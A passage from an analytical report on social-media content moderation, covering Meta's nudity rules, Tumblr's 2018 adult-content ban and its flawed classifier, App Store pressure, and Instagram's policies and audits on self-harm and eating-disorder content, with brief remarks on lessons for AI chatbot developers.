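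SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, argued that Meta made fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations. Meta's later figures support this. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reported that about one in ten removals worldwide was still wrong. The share of removals that were wrong had at most halved, which is too little to explain a 75 percent fall in the number of wrong removals. If the US pattern resembled the global one, Meta must also have been removing much less. A study by the Danish organization Digitalt Ansvar found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74 percent during 2025, according to the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*.

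The effect on harmful content is less clear. Meta estimates how often users encounter violating material. In the first quarter after the change, its estimate for bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent, and its estimate for violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent. Meta attributed part of the second increase to its effort to reduce mistakes. By the second quarter of 2026, the estimate for violent content was 0.20–0.21 percent, but Meta had changed how it labeled its samples in the meantime. It attributed the latest rise to world events.

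Nudity also appeared to increase on both platforms in 2025, which Meta attributed largely to the same measurement changes. It then fell on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11 percent at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent by mid-2026. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits the decline to large language models that caught violations Meta's older systems had missed. Across all policies, about 91 percent of removals on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram were correct. Better classifiers may therefore let Meta catch more nudity without returning to its earlier error rate, although Meta has not published a separate accuracy figure for nudity.

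### The case for a bright line

Meta says it removes sexual imagery by default because reviewers cannot reliably tell from a photograph whether a naked person agreed to its publication, or whether that person is 18 or 17. A wrong guess can cause severe and permanent harm. According to a United Nations report that the Board cited, women make up 90 percent of the victims of intimate images shared without consent.

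A simple rule also helps thousands of reviewers in different countries reach the same decision. Meta told the Board that moral standards on nudity vary too much between cultures to serve as a global rule. A ban on visible nipples at least gives reviewers a specific feature to check for.

These are good arguments for a strict default, but they justify Meta's actual rule less well. A breastfeeding photograph doesn't show whether its subject consented either, but Meta allows it. The exceptions have also removed much of the consistency that a simple rule should bring, because reviewers have to assess scars and gender identity. The Board suggested that Meta could instead make more use of age limits and warning screens, and strengthen its separate rules on exploitation.

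A rule about body parts can also allow content that the person shown obviously did not consent to. In 2026, the Oversight Board considered an AI-generated video that impersonated a real woman, showing her in a tight dress with her underwear briefly visible. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026) records that the company found no nudity violation and left the video up for adults. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended that it treat AI-generated sexualized impersonation as a sign that the person had not consented.

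For AI developers, the argument from consent is strongest for images of real people. It barely applies to a written story about fictional adults, because the writer can state their ages and they have no privacy to violate. A developer that bans such stories needs another reason, such as the risk to young users or the demands of its business partners.

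## Tumblr: the 2018 adult-content ban and its partial reversal in 2022

Apple was the business partner that mattered most to Tumblr. In December 2018, Tumblr announced a ban on nearly all sexual images, about two weeks after Apple removed the Tumblr app from the App Store. Tumblr allowed nudity again in November 2022, under a different owner, but not explicit sex.

### Permissive rules, 2007–2018

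Tumblr launched in 2007, and for most of the next decade its community guidelines did not specifically mention nudity or sex, according to *The Tumblr Porn Ban* (Pettis, 2020). In 2012 its chief executive, David Karp, said that Tumblr was "an excellent platform for porn" and that he had no moral objection to it.

Tumblr users rated their own blogs. They were meant to choose "NSFW" (not safe for work) for occasional nudity and "adult" for substantial nudity, as Social Media Collective's *Tumblr, NSFW porn blogging, and the challenge of checkpoints* (2013) explains. The article cites an estimate that adult material made up roughly a tenth of Tumblr, or more.

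In 2017, Tumblr added Safe Mode, which hid explicit content based on the rating of the whole blog instead of checking each post. PhoneArena's *Tumblr rolls out post filter that accidentally hides LGBTQ+ content, apologizes* reports that some LGBTQ bloggers had rated their blogs NSFW as a courtesy to other users, so Safe Mode hid everything they posted. LiveJournal had made a similar mistake when it judged journals by their listed interests.

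### From illegal images to a ban on legal ones

Apple removed Tumblr's app because some users had shared child sexual abuse images, which Tumblr already prohibited. On December 3, Tumblr's new chief executive, Jeff D'Onofrio, announced a far broader rule, which took effect on December 17. *Tumblr to Ban ‘Adult Content.’ Some Users Aren’t Happy* (Stampler, 2018) reports that the rule prohibited photographs, videos and GIFs of real genitals or "female-presenting nipples", and any image of a sex act, including drawings, with exceptions for breastfeeding, childbirth, health, art, and political or newsworthy nudity. Tumblr still allowed written erotica, so the case is better evidence about AI-generated images than about chatbot stories.

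Apple probably triggered the ban, but Tumblr never confirmed it. The digital rights group EFF noted that Indonesia had also blocked Tumblr over pornography that year. In *What Tumblr's Ban on 'Adult Content' Actually Did*, EFF names another possible factor, SESTA/FOSTA, a 2018 US law that made platforms liable for some user content connected with prostitution. Tumblr claimed it had been considering a ban for a while, according to Statista's *Porn Ban Hits Tumblr Where It Hurts*.

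EFF argued that Tumblr should have hired people to enforce its existing rule against abuse images instead of banning legal material. Moderators would still have had to search for illegal images among a great deal of legal pornography, some of it showing people whose ages they could not easily check. A complete ban made that task simpler, but it also restricted users who had done nothing wrong. More than 600,000 people signed a petition against the ban, according to The Independent's *Tumblr porn ban*, but Tumblr went ahead with it.

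### A classifier that flagged the permitted examples

Tumblr relied on software to find adult images and on people to help train and correct it. Developers typically train such a classifier on millions of images already sorted into pornography and everything else, according to a Wired report quoted by Best Practice AI. The classifier learns which visual patterns distinguish the two groups and scores new images by those patterns, without using any information about why people posted them.

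According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the algorithms Tumblr used to enforce the ban came from Safe Mode, an optional filter. Their errors became more serious under the ban, because a wrongly flagged post was hidden from everyone except its owner, not just from people who had the filter on. Tumblr notified the owner, who could appeal.

On the day the ban took effect, Tumblr's staff published a GIF with four examples of nudity that the new rules allowed. Gizmodo's *Tumblr’s Porn Filter Flags Its Own Examples of ‘Permitted’ Nudity* reports that the filter immediately hid the same GIF when the site's reporters uploaded it from an ordinary account. When they uploaded the four images separately, the filter hid two, which appeared to show a breast ultrasound and a pro-choice protest. The rules allowed both because of their context, which a classifier trained to separate pornography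 from everything else could easily miss.

The filter flagged images that even a rule with no exceptions would have allowed, so context does not explain all the errors. EFF listed puppies, raw chicken and fully clothed selfies among the flagged images. Sarah Burstein, a law professor who posted design patents, found that the filter had flagged drawings of a tire, a hanger and a boot scrubber, almost all black-and-white diagrams.

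The filter also missed pornography. Automated accounts known as porn bots posted pictures of attractive but clothed people, or copied other users' posts, and added links to pornographic websites. Pilipets and Paasonen (2020), in *Nipples, memes, and algorithmic failure*, point out that the bots could thus comply with a rule about what images showed. A stricter image classifier would have hidden more innocent posts without stopping the bots, so Tumblr needed to look at links and account behavior instead.

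These examples show that Tumblr put the system into general use before it could handle the company's own test cases. D'Onofrio had warned users in the announcement that "there will be mistakes." The examples can't give an error rate, because people share the funniest and most upsetting mistakes, not the thousands of correct decisions.

### New York City's settlement

New York City's Commission on Human Rights opened an investigation in December 2018 after reports that the ban would particularly affect LGBTQ users. It reached a settlement with Tumblr in January 2022, without filing a formal complaint. According to Robertson, in *Tumblr is settling with NYC’s human rights agency*, Tumblr agreed to:

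- revise its appeals process;
- hire an expert on sexual orientation and gender identity, and train its moderators;
- have a specialist check its algorithms for bias against LGBTQ content;
- reexamine 3,000 cases in which users had successfully appealed a removal.

The commission did not publish its evidence of bias, so outsiders cannot tell how much more often the filter flagged LGBTQ posts. The city's law does not require proof that a company meant to discriminate. This matters because, even without such intent, wrong flags most affect people who post many pictures of bodies, for example to document a gender transition.

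The 3,000 cases were all errors that Tumblr had already admitted, so they did not include users who lost their appeals or never appealed. By then Tumblr had also replaced the algorithm, it told Engadget. The settlement could improve the new system, but it came too late for most people affected by the old one.

Robertson attributes the deal largely to Automattic, the owner of WordPress.com, which bought Tumblr in 2019 and cooperated with the investigation. YouTube, by contrast, defeated two lawsuits from LGBTQ and Black creators who alleged discrimination. US law gives platforms wide freedom to moderate, so a company that fought the case might well have won.

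### How much traffic Tumblr lost

The most widely quoted evidence of the ban's effect comes from the analytics company SimilarWeb, which counted 521 million visits in December 2018, 437 million in January 2019 and 370 million in February, a fall of 29 percent over the period. The Independent's headline described the first month's drop as one-fifth of users deserting the site, and PinkNews' *Tumblr suffers 150 million drop in traffic after porn ban* (2019) called the visits page views. But one person can make many visits, and each visit can include many pages. Visits can fall sharply when regular users check the site less often, even if few leave permanently.

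The earlier baseline also matters. Techweez (2019) gives a figure of 642 million for February 2018, from Statista, whose later numbers match SimilarWeb's. Tumblr was therefore losing traffic well before the ban. February is also a short month, so daily averages make a fairer comparison:

| Month | Visits | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | 642 million | 22.9 million |
| December 2018 | 521 million | 16.8 million |
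| January 2019 | 437 million | 14.1 million |
| February 2019 | 370 million | 13.2 million |

Average daily traffic fell by 21 percent from December 2018 to February 2019, with most of the drop in the first month. It had already been falling by about 3 percent a month between February and December 2018. If that decline had continued, Tumblr would have had about 442 million visits in February 2019, but the actual figure was 16 percent lower. On this rough estimate, the earlier decline and the shorter month account for about half of the widely cited loss of 150 million visits.

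The estimate could be too high or too low because it draws on a trend over only two months, and one of them, December, was unusual. Some users may have visited more often that month to save their work or follow the protest. Others may have left as soon as they heard about the ban, and new iPhone users could not download the app for part of the month. The figures may also omit most of Tumblr's activity, since The Independent describes them as visits to the website and Automattic later said that most page views came from mobile apps.

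Tumblr's sale price is a worse measure of the damage. Yahoo paid $1.1 billion for the company in 2013. Verizon, which acquired Tumblr with Yahoo in 2017, sold it to Automattic in August 2019 for less than $3 million, according to *Tumblr is letting us be naked again* (Smith, 2022). But Tumblr's business had never been sound or profitable, as Pilipets and Paasonen note, so the ban cannot explain the whole drop in its value.

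### Who posted adult content, and who saw it

Coletto, Aiello and colleagues (2017), in *Adult content consumption in online social networks*, concluded that pornography on Tumblr spread widely from a very small group of producers, and that men and women under 25 viewed it at similar rates.

Their earlier paper, *On the Behaviour of Deviant Communities in Online Social Networks* (2016), explains the method. The researchers, two of whom worked for Yahoo, took 146 million US search queries that had led people to Tumblr in the first seven months of 2015. They began with a list of pornographic search terms, found the blogs those searches led to, and expanded the list with other searches that led to the same blogs. After six rounds they had 198,000 blogs. They then mapped who followed and reblogged these blogs in a sample of about 130 million users.

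The producers made up only 0.1 percent of the network of followers. The companion paper, *Pornography consumption in Social Media* (2016), reports that about 22 percent of the sample were consumers, who followed a producer or liked or reblogged the material. According to figures Stampler cites, another 28 percent saw it unintentionally because someone they followed had reblogged it.

These shares are approximate. The method favored blogs popular in search results and counted anyone who followed even one producer as a consumer. The sample also began with producers and expanded through their connections, which may have raised the share of consumers. Even so, the results contradict the petition's claim that porn was 90 percent of the reason anyone used Tumblr. They also suggest that Tumblr could have kept the material away from people who didn't want it by acting on a small number of accounts.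 Luca Maria Aiello, one of the researchers, told Motherboard that Tumblr could have confined adult content to interested users, as the photo-sharing site Flickr did.

### What the protesters objected to

Sybert (2021), in *The demise of #NSFW*, analyzed 238 Tumblr posts about the ban and found that users defended what they saw as the community's values and questioned the owners' right to govern it. Pettis, who studied the announcement and users' responses, similarly argues that permission to post pornography had represented personal freedom, even to people who never posted any.

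Pilipets and Paasonen collected a larger sample of 44,911 posts from November 2018 to August 2019 with tags such as "censorship" and "tumblr purge", and kept the 7,306 that mentioned "porn" or "NSFW". The most common pair of words was "porn bots", which appeared 1,908 times in December alone. Users were angry that Tumblr had hidden artists' work while leaving spam in place. The most widely shared image, a screenshot of Tumblr's filter flagging the company's own announcement of the ban, attracted 176,664 likes, reblogs and comments.

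The protest peaked in December and shrank quickly in January. Pilipets and Paasonen read this as growing disenchantment, but posts on Tumblr can't show whether the protesters had accepted the rule, lost interest or left. Both studies also selected posts about the dispute, so neither measures what most users thought.

Some artists, sex workers and LGBTQ users moved to Pillowfort, DeviantArt and newTumbl, but Pilipets and Paasonen do not say how many did. In 2022, Automattic's chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, still hoped someone would start a service to replace what people had got from porn on Tumblr, which suggests that none of these sites had fully replaced it.

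### Transgender users and later errors

Transgender users had particular reasons to value Tumblr before the ban. Pettis describes the site as a place where LGBTQ people could explore identities they could not safely express elsewhere, drawing on earlier research that includes Fink and Miller's study of trans media on Tumblr from 2011 to 2013. This research helps explain what transgender users stood to lose, but it does not measure how many left after the ban.

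Complaints continued after Tumblr replaced the 2018 classifier. In 2023, contractors wrongly put "mature" and "sexual themes" labels on trans-related posts, according to a 2024 statement by trans employees of Tumblr and Automattic. Tumblr stopped the contractors from applying labels after users reported the pattern. Human reviewers made these decisions, so image recognition alone cannot explain the errors.

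In March 2026, an automated system banned fewer than 200 accounts in one afternoon, some of them by mistake. *An automated moderation error left Tumblr users panicked* (Bonifield, 2026) reports that many users thought trans women were the main victims. Automattic apologized, restored the accounts it had wrongly banned and switched the system off. It said there was no evidence that trans users were disproportionately affected, but did not publish the figures needed to check this.

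### Apple's rules after the ban

The ban got Tumblr back into the App Store but did not end its problems with Apple. On December 21, 2021, Tumblr said it was widening its definition of sensitive content in the iPhone app to comply with Apple's guidelines. Quartz reported that one user then found at least 446 search terms that the app blocked, including "girl", "me", "single dad", "depression" and "testicular cancer".

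Apple's guidelines prohibited pornography, encouragement of self-harm and anything "just plain creepy". As far as anyone outside the two companies knows, Apple had not asked for a ban on the word "girl". But a company that could lose its app over such a vague standard has good reason to block too much, since a rejected app could lose Tumblr much of its business. Blocking searches for "depression" has little effect on Tumblr and mainly hurts users looking for other people with the same illness.

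Other companies made similar compromises. According to EFF, the chat service Discord blocked everyone using its iPhone app from opening adult servers, whatever their age. An app store can change what people see on one kind of phone without changing the rules of the whole service.

### Nudity returns behind a label

In September 2022, Tumblr introduced community labels for posts about addiction, violence and sexual themes. Users could choose to hide, blur or show labeled posts. On November 1, Tumblr announced the end of its almost four-year ban on ordinary nudity. Posts with nudity would need the appropriate label, and "visual depictions of sexually explicit acts" remained forbidden.

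The Verge reported that Mullenweg said app stores, particularly Apple's, still required Tumblr to keep labeled posts away from younger users and show them only to people who had opted in. Tumblr had begun collecting birthdays to do this. With those controls, Tumblr could show some adults a photograph in the same app where it had banned that photograph for everyone in 2018. Tumblr had probably banned more in 2018 than it needed to, unless Apple had been much stricter then.

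### Mullenweg's case against the old rules

Mullenweg ruled out a return to the old rules in a September 2022 post titled "Why 'Go Nuts, Show Nuts' Doesn't Work in 2022". Pluralistic's *Porn on Tumblr is a complicated subject* explains his four main reasons.

Mullenweg thought payment companies had even more power than app stores. If they objected to pornography on Tumblr, they could also cut off Automattic's other products, including WordPress hosting. Allowing it would have put more than 2,000 jobs at risk, not only those at Tumblr. Banks and card networks have also driven adult-content bans at OnlyFans, Steam and itch.io.

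Mobile apps supplied 40 percent of Tumblr's signups and 85 percent of its page views. Mullenweg said that Apple's decisions varied by reviewer, so even a routine update could lead to a block. He expected that a permanent App Store ban would force Tumblr to close.

Like Meta, Mullenweg thought it was very hard to verify from a sexual image that the people shown were adults and had consented, and phone cameras had made such images far easier to produce. A platform that hosts illegal images risks being prosecuted and harming the people shown.

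An adult site may also need specialized providers for hosting, network connections and protection from attacks, because many ordinary suppliers refuse to serve adult sites. Many investment funds cannot invest in them.

Mullenweg estimated that an adult social network would need at least $7 million a year for every million daily users, or about two cents per user per day. This covers storage, bandwidth, moderation, legal compliance and developers. Any social network has to pay for most of these things, so the figure is not the extra cost of allowing pornography, which he did not estimate.

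### The Reddit and Twitter exceptions

Reddit and Twitter allowed pornography and kept their apps in Apple's store, which shows that a mainstream social app can host it. Mullenweg guessed that both were too big for Apple to block, while Tumblr, with 102 million monthly visitors, was small enough to make an example of. He also suggested that Apple might sometimes block Twitter's updates without the public finding out.

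Reddit was larger than Tumblr, ranking 13th among US websites in February 2019 to Tumblr's 51st, according to SimilarWeb figures in The Mary Sue's *Tumblr traffic decline since adult NFSW ban*. Twitter was large too, but some of its staff still saw a risk when the company considered letting users sell adult content in 2022. A former employee told Platformer that some colleagues had warned managers that the plan could draw Apple's attention to the pornography already on Twitter and put its app at risk.

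Twitter dropped the plan for another reason. An internal team found that the company could not "accurately detect child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity at scale". The finding supports Mullenweg's argument about consent and age, but Twitter went on hosting free pornography despite it. The problem therefore didn't make hosting pornography impossible, but created a risk that Twitter accepted and Tumblr refused.

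The payment argument also applied less to Twitter, which earned most of its money from advertisers, than to Automattic, which relied heavily on customers who paid for websites and subscriptions. Automattic had more to lose if a card network objected, and less to gain from allowing adult content, because Tumblr was a small part of its business. Mullenweg's argument is a convincing account of why Automattic would not take the risk, but it is less convincing as proof that no company could.

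Companies that sell AI subscriptions through phone apps earn money more like Automattic than like Twitter, but they vary greatly in size. If size is what protected Reddit and Twitter, Apple can more easily force a small companion-chatbot company to ban erotica than it can force OpenAI to do so.

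## Instagram: rules on self-harm and eating-disorder content

Instagram has tightened its rules on self-harm several times since 2012 and has not substantially loosened them. Publicity about a girl's death did more to change the rules than any app store did. The biggest change came in February 2019, when Instagram stopped letting people post graphic pictures of their own injuries to seek support.

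### Blocked hashtags and altered spellings

In April 2012, Instagram banned content that encouraged self-harm or eating disorders. It also stopped showing search results for some hashtags and showed a warning before the results for others. Blocking a hashtag made posts that used it harder to find but did not delete them.

Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech published a large study of these blocks in 2016. A later paper on the same data, *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation* (2017), describes how they collected it. They could not search for many of the blocked hashtags, so in late 2014 they started from nine related ones that still worked. They spent 30 days gathering posts with those nine, then listed the 222 most popular hashtags that promoted eating disorders, excluding ambiguous ones and those about recovery. This gave them 6.5 million posts,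 which they narrowed to about 2.5 million from 2011 to 2014. They then matched hundreds of altered spellings to the original hashtags by hand.

Users got around Instagram's blocks on words by misspelling them, and the misspellings became more elaborate over time. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reported that posts with altered spellings attracted 15 to 30 percent more likes and comments than posts with the original spellings, and more often discussed self-harm, isolation and suicide. A later paper found that newcomers drove the shift to more elaborate misspellings, and that those who adopted the most altered spellings tended to stay active for longer.

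Georgia Tech also claimed in its headline that banning words makes things worse, but the data can't show that. Suppose 100 people use a hashtag and a block drives away the 70 who were only mildly interested. The 30 who learn the new spelling will look more engaged and more unwell, on average, than the original 100, even if none of them has changed. The researchers could not count the people who gave up, so they could not tell whether the community would have been larger or smaller without the blocks. They did show that a determined group could easily evade a list of banned words.

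Chancellor proposed leaving the hashtags searchable but showing links to help organizations first, or suggesting recovery-related terms in the search box. Instagram did show such messages for some searches. Eating-disorder specialists told BuzzFeed News that they liked the idea, but users could dismiss the message and see the results, so it was more likely to help a casual searcher than someone at high risk.

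### Molly Russell and the 2019 ban

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017 after viewing a large amount of material about depression, self-harm and suicide online. In January 2019 her father, Ian Russell, told the BBC he believed Instagram was partly responsible. A Telegraph investigation had reported several months before the February ban that Instagram recommended self-harm accounts to users who liked similar ones. The company did not change its rule until the Russell family spoke publicly.

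Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, responded in a newspaper article in early February. He admitted that Instagram relied heavily on users to report these images and did not find enough of them before other people saw them (Fortune, 2019). Days later, he announced two new rules in *Changes We're Making to Do More to Support and Protect* (Mosseri, 2019). Instagram would remove all graphic images of self-harm, including those it had previously allowed as "admission", where people disclosed their own struggles. It would leave up non-graphic content, such as pictures of healed scars, but keep it out of search, hashtags and recommendations.

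On October 27, 2019, Instagram extended the ban to drawings, memes and graphic scenes from films or comics. Digital Trends reports that it also covered associated material that did not show self-harm or suicide directly. *Instagram bans drawings and memes depicting self-harm* (Dawson, 2019) reports Mosseri as saying that the change would take time to implement fully. A drawing can be made without injuring anyone, so the case for this extension rested on how drawings might affect viewers. This reason is broader than the consent argument behind Meta's nudity rule, and it could in principle apply to any kind of fiction.

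At the September 2022 inquest into Molly's death, her father said he believed the platforms' algorithms had pushed her toward disturbing posts and contributed to her death (Fortune, 2022). The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content, and that this content had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way.

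As coroner, Walker ruled only on how Molly died, so the finding does not measure the risk to other users. It also does not show whether the 2019 ban worked, because Molly saw the material under the earlier rules.

During the inquest, Meta told Fortune that it had found 98.4 percent of the suicide and self-harm content it acted on between April and June 2022 before anyone reported it. This figure shows how little Meta's enforcement depended on user reports, but not what share of the violations it caught. If 10,000 posts break a rule and Meta removes 1,000 of them, including 984 it found before anyone reported them, it can report 98.4 percent while the other 9,000 stay up.

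### One post and several readers

A teenager might post a picture of her healed scars and write that she has not hurt herself for a year. Her friends can congratulate her, and the post may encourage a stranger who is trying to stop. It may also give another stranger an urge to self-harm. Without the caption, a moderator would struggle to tell whether the picture was a record of recovery, a request for help or an invitation to others to self-harm.

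More information would not always settle the matter. A moderator who mistakes a breast cancer photograph for pornography would correct the decision on learning its purpose. With self-harm, a moderator could know exactly why someone posted a picture and still have to choose between that person's interests and those of the people who might see it. (A private chatbot conversation has no such audience, so the developers of ChatGPT and Character.AI face this conflict in a milder form.)

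Before 2019, Instagram gave more weight to the interests of the person posting. Mosseri said experts had told the company that letting people disclose self-harm could help them get support. For the new policy, Instagram consulted experts including the UK's Centre for Mental Health and the US suicide-prevention group Save.org. They still thought young people needed safe places to discuss their experiences online, but they collectively advised that graphic images could unintentionally promote self-harm, even when the person posting them was admitting they were struggling.

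Supportive replies can make people feel less alone, but they may also reward self-harm. For *I just finally wanted to belong somewhere*, researchers interviewed people who had posted pictures of their injuries on Instagram. Participants knew that these pictures got more attention than their other pictures, and many had followed similar accounts before posting their own. The same researchers had earlier found that pictures of more serious wounds attracted more attention, which could give someone a reason to post worse ones.

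Instagram's 2019 rule avoided part of the problem because it depended on how graphic a picture was, which reviewers can judge more consistently than why someone posted it. The compromise disadvantaged people who posted about recovery, because others with the same experience could no longer find them by searching.

### Separate rules for teenagers

In January 2024, less than three months after dozens of US states sued Meta over harm to young users, the company announced that Instagram and Facebook would hide posts about self-harm and eating disorders from teenagers, even if someone they followed had shared them (Meta, *New Protections to Give Teens More Age-Appropriate Experiences on Our Apps*, 2024). Adults could still post about their own struggles.

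Like Tumblr's labels for nudity, the rule let Meta protect teenagers without removing the posts for adults. But a 16-year-old who wrote about her recovery could now lose readers her own age, who were the most likely to have had similar experiences. The rule also depended on Meta knowing users' ages, and teenagers could lie about theirs.

Meta introduced Teen Accounts, with stricter default settings, in September 2024. When it cut back automated moderation in January 2025, it said it would continue to scan for content that encouraged suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. In October 2025, it modeled the Teen Accounts settings on the PG-13 film rating and said it would block a wider range of search terms, including misspellings, a problem Chancellor and colleagues had documented in 2016.

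Broderick (2026), in *Parents can now get Meta alerts about teens’ suicide, self-harm searches*, reports that Meta now notifies parents who use its supervision tools if their child repeatedly searches for suicide or self-harm on Facebook or Instagram. An alert could get a child help quickly, but the prospect of one could also deter a child who is not ready to talk to their family from searching at all, including for support.

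The most recent changes came from a lawsuit by 29 state attorneys general, which Meta agreed to settle for $18 billion in August 2026, according to *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026). PBS reports that Meta promised controls on harmful content about eating disorders and self-harm, and stronger age checks. Meta (2026) also described daily time limits that teenagers cannot turn off and nighttime blocks that are on by default.

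The first measures are due in December 2026, and more will follow in 2027. Teenagers in the US will be able to choose a feed that shows only accounts they follow, in chronological order, and supervising parents will be able to make it the default. The feed should reduce accidental exposure through recommendations, but it will do much less for a teenager who already follows accounts that promote self-harm. Meta will also find these commitments harder to reverse than its own policies, because it made them in a legal agreement with the states.

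### Tests of whether Instagram enforces its rules

In 2024, the Danish organization Digitalt Ansvar set up a private network of fake Instagram accounts, some of them for young teenagers. Over a month, the researchers shared 85 increasingly graphic posts about self-harm, according to Aaj English TV's *Instagram failing to control self-harm content targeting teenagers*. Digitalt Ansvar (2024) reported that Instagram removed none of them, including obvious violations. An AI tool the group built flagged 38 percent of the self-harm images and 88 percent of the most severe ones.

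Instagram removed none of the 85 posts, which is informative even though the sample is small. If Instagram had an independent chance r of removing each post, the chance that all 85 would survive is (1 − r)⁸⁵. That is about 1 in 8,000 for a removal rate of 10 percent, and about 1 in 20 for a rate of 3.5 percent. The posts were not independent, since they came from one network, and public posts might have attracted reports. The test is therefore good evidence that Instagram's automated detection failed in this private network, but it does not give a removal rate for the whole platform.

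Meta replied that it had removed more than 12 million pieces of suicide and self-injury content from Instagram in the first half of 2024, 99 percent of it before anyone reported it. Like the figure Meta gave during the inquest, this does not answer the criticism, because Meta could have removed that much content and still missed every post in a private network.

Relying on reports has its own problems. The Danish psychologist Lotte Rubæk left Meta's group of expert advisers on self-harm in 2024 over its failure to remove such images. Her patients told her that images they reported often stayed up, according to The Guardian's *Leading adviser quits over Instagram’s failure to remove self-harm content*. When she reported a picture of an emaciated woman in 2021, Instagram replied that it did not have enough moderators to look at the picture.

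For Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, and the university research group Cybersecurity for Democracy tested 47 Instagram safety tools for teenagers. According to the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity founded by Molly Russell's family, 30 tools were missing or ineffective, nine reduced harm but had limitations, and eight worked fully. The testers also found that Instagram's search box suggested terms and accounts related to suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

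Many of the 47 tools concerned unwanted messages or excessive use, so not all of the 30 failures were failures to hide self-harm content. Meta said that the report misrepresented how its tools worked, and that teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content. The report's findings and Meta's claim about exposure could both be true, because average exposure can fall even if most of the individual tools do not do what Meta promised.

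Reuters confirmed some of the findings. Its report, carried by Daily Sabah, describes a teenage test account that reached anorexia-related content after a trivial change to a search term Meta had blocked. Internal documents also showed safety employees had warned that Meta was not maintaining its automated detection of eating-disorder and self-harm content. Classifiers become less accurate as users change their language and pictures, so without maintenance, a company's ability to enforce a rule can decline even if the rule stays the same.

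In June 2026, researchers at New York University's Cybersafety Research Center published a wider audit of child safety features on Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* reports that only 35 of the 86 features worked as described and were realistic for children to find and use. Some of the other 51 may have worked but been too hard for children to find or use. According to NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds*, the failures let users bypass restrictions on self-harm and eating-disorder content. The companies largely disputed the findings, arguing that their features worked as intended.

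The 2025 and 2026 results do not show whether Instagram improved, because the 2026 test covered four platforms and also considered whether children could find each feature.

### Evidence about exposure and evidence about removal

There is reasonable evidence that seeing self-harm content hurts some people, but much less evidence that Instagram's removals have helped them. Evidence of harm does not establish that a ban works, because the company could miss most of the content or users could find it elsewhere. A ban could also remove support that was doing some of them good.

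*Suicide and self-harm content on Instagram* (Picardo, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020) found only ten studies of the subject published between 2010 and 2019. Depending on the study, between 9 and 66 percent of the sampled posts contained self-harm or suicide content. The studies sampled posts from related hashtags, so these figures do not describe Instagram as a whole. Only one study examined the connection between this content and self-harm offline. It found negative emotional effects on some users and preliminary evidence of harmful effects on behavior.

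A much larger survey by the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), *Social Media, Eating Disorders, and Self-Harm Risk* (2026), drew 2,670 responses: 2,344 from people with an eating disorder, 174 from professionals and 152 from caregivers. Among those with an eating disorder, 82 percent reported disordered eating after seeing content about bodies on social media. Of the professionals, 85 percent said clients at least sometimes described symptoms getting worse in connection with social media.

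People who had been triggered by social media spent about as much time online as people who had not. The two groups differed much more in what they saw and how easily they could avoid it. One respondent had blocked anything that seemed disordered but said "still it finds its way into my feed". These findings are a reason to doubt that the settlement's time limits will do much about eating disorders unless the content changes too.

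Time online was more closely related to posting about self-harm, which rose from 2 percent of respondents online for less than an hour a day to 44 percent of those online for more than six hours. But the survey asked everyone only once, so it cannot show whether spending more time online led people to post about self-harm or whether people who were already unwell spent more time online. NEDA also invited anyone interested to respond, which probably attracted people with strong experiences, good or bad.

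The case for removal is harder to test because no published study appears to have followed users before and after the 2019 ban to see whether they harmed themselves less. Picardo and colleagues reported that studies of Instagram's earlier efforts had found them not very effective. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Preventable Yet Pervasive* (2023) still found suicide and self-harm material under Instagram hashtags more than four years after the ban. These studies show weak enforcement, so they provide little evidence about what a well-enforced ban would do.

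Comparisons between platforms offer some support for moderation. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on Reddit, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter). People sought support in similar ways on all three, but X, which had the weakest moderation, was more prone to closed groups that amplified pro-anorexia messages. The platforms also differ in their users and design, so moderation may not explain the whole gap. An earlier review of 19 studies, *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs*, found less graphic self-harm imagery and more recovery-oriented content on Twitter than on Instagram or Tumblr. The two papers differ on Twitter partly because they studied different subjects in different years, which is a reason not to treat either as a lasting ranking of platforms.

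NEDA found a similar contrast in 2026. People who mainly used Reddit reported less harm than others on most measures, and 27 percent said other users offered support resources, the highest share for any platform. On Discord, where much of the conversation takes place in private groups, 48 percent had posted their own content about self-harm or suicide. On Instagram, 19 percent had done so about self-harm and 22 percent about suicidal thoughts.

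Discord may attract people who are already more unwell, but if banning this content on Instagram sends users to groups like these, they could get less help and more encouragement.

### What clinicians and users want

Rubæk left her advisory role because she wanted Instagram to remove more, and some of her patients had themselves tried to get images taken down. Many of the people asking for stricter enforcement have therefore experienced self-harm or treated it, and they want Instagram to apply its existing rules.

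Others with the same illnesses fear losing the people who understand them. One person with an eating disorder told NEDA that social media was the only place they felt connected to others in their position. "Despite the downsides, it's kept me alive," they said, and they asked people to stop trying to silence those who were struggling. *Conformity of Mental Illness through Content Moderation* (2020), based on two years of observing and interviewing people with eating disorders online, found that moderation pressured people to present their illness in an acceptable form. This may be hardest for those who are not yet recovering.

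NEDA's own position falls between these views. It opposes broad bans because they can isolate people who depend on peer support or push them into less moderated spaces. It wants platforms to stop amplifying harmful content, give users effective ways to avoid it and preserve groups where people help one another. But its survey shows why platforms cannot leave those groups alone. When people posted about extreme dieting, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, 22 percent of responses treated it as normal, the most common reaction. Eighteen percent discouraged the behavior, 16 percent offered support resources and 5 percent openly encouraged it.

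## Pornhub: where viewers went when content and access were cut

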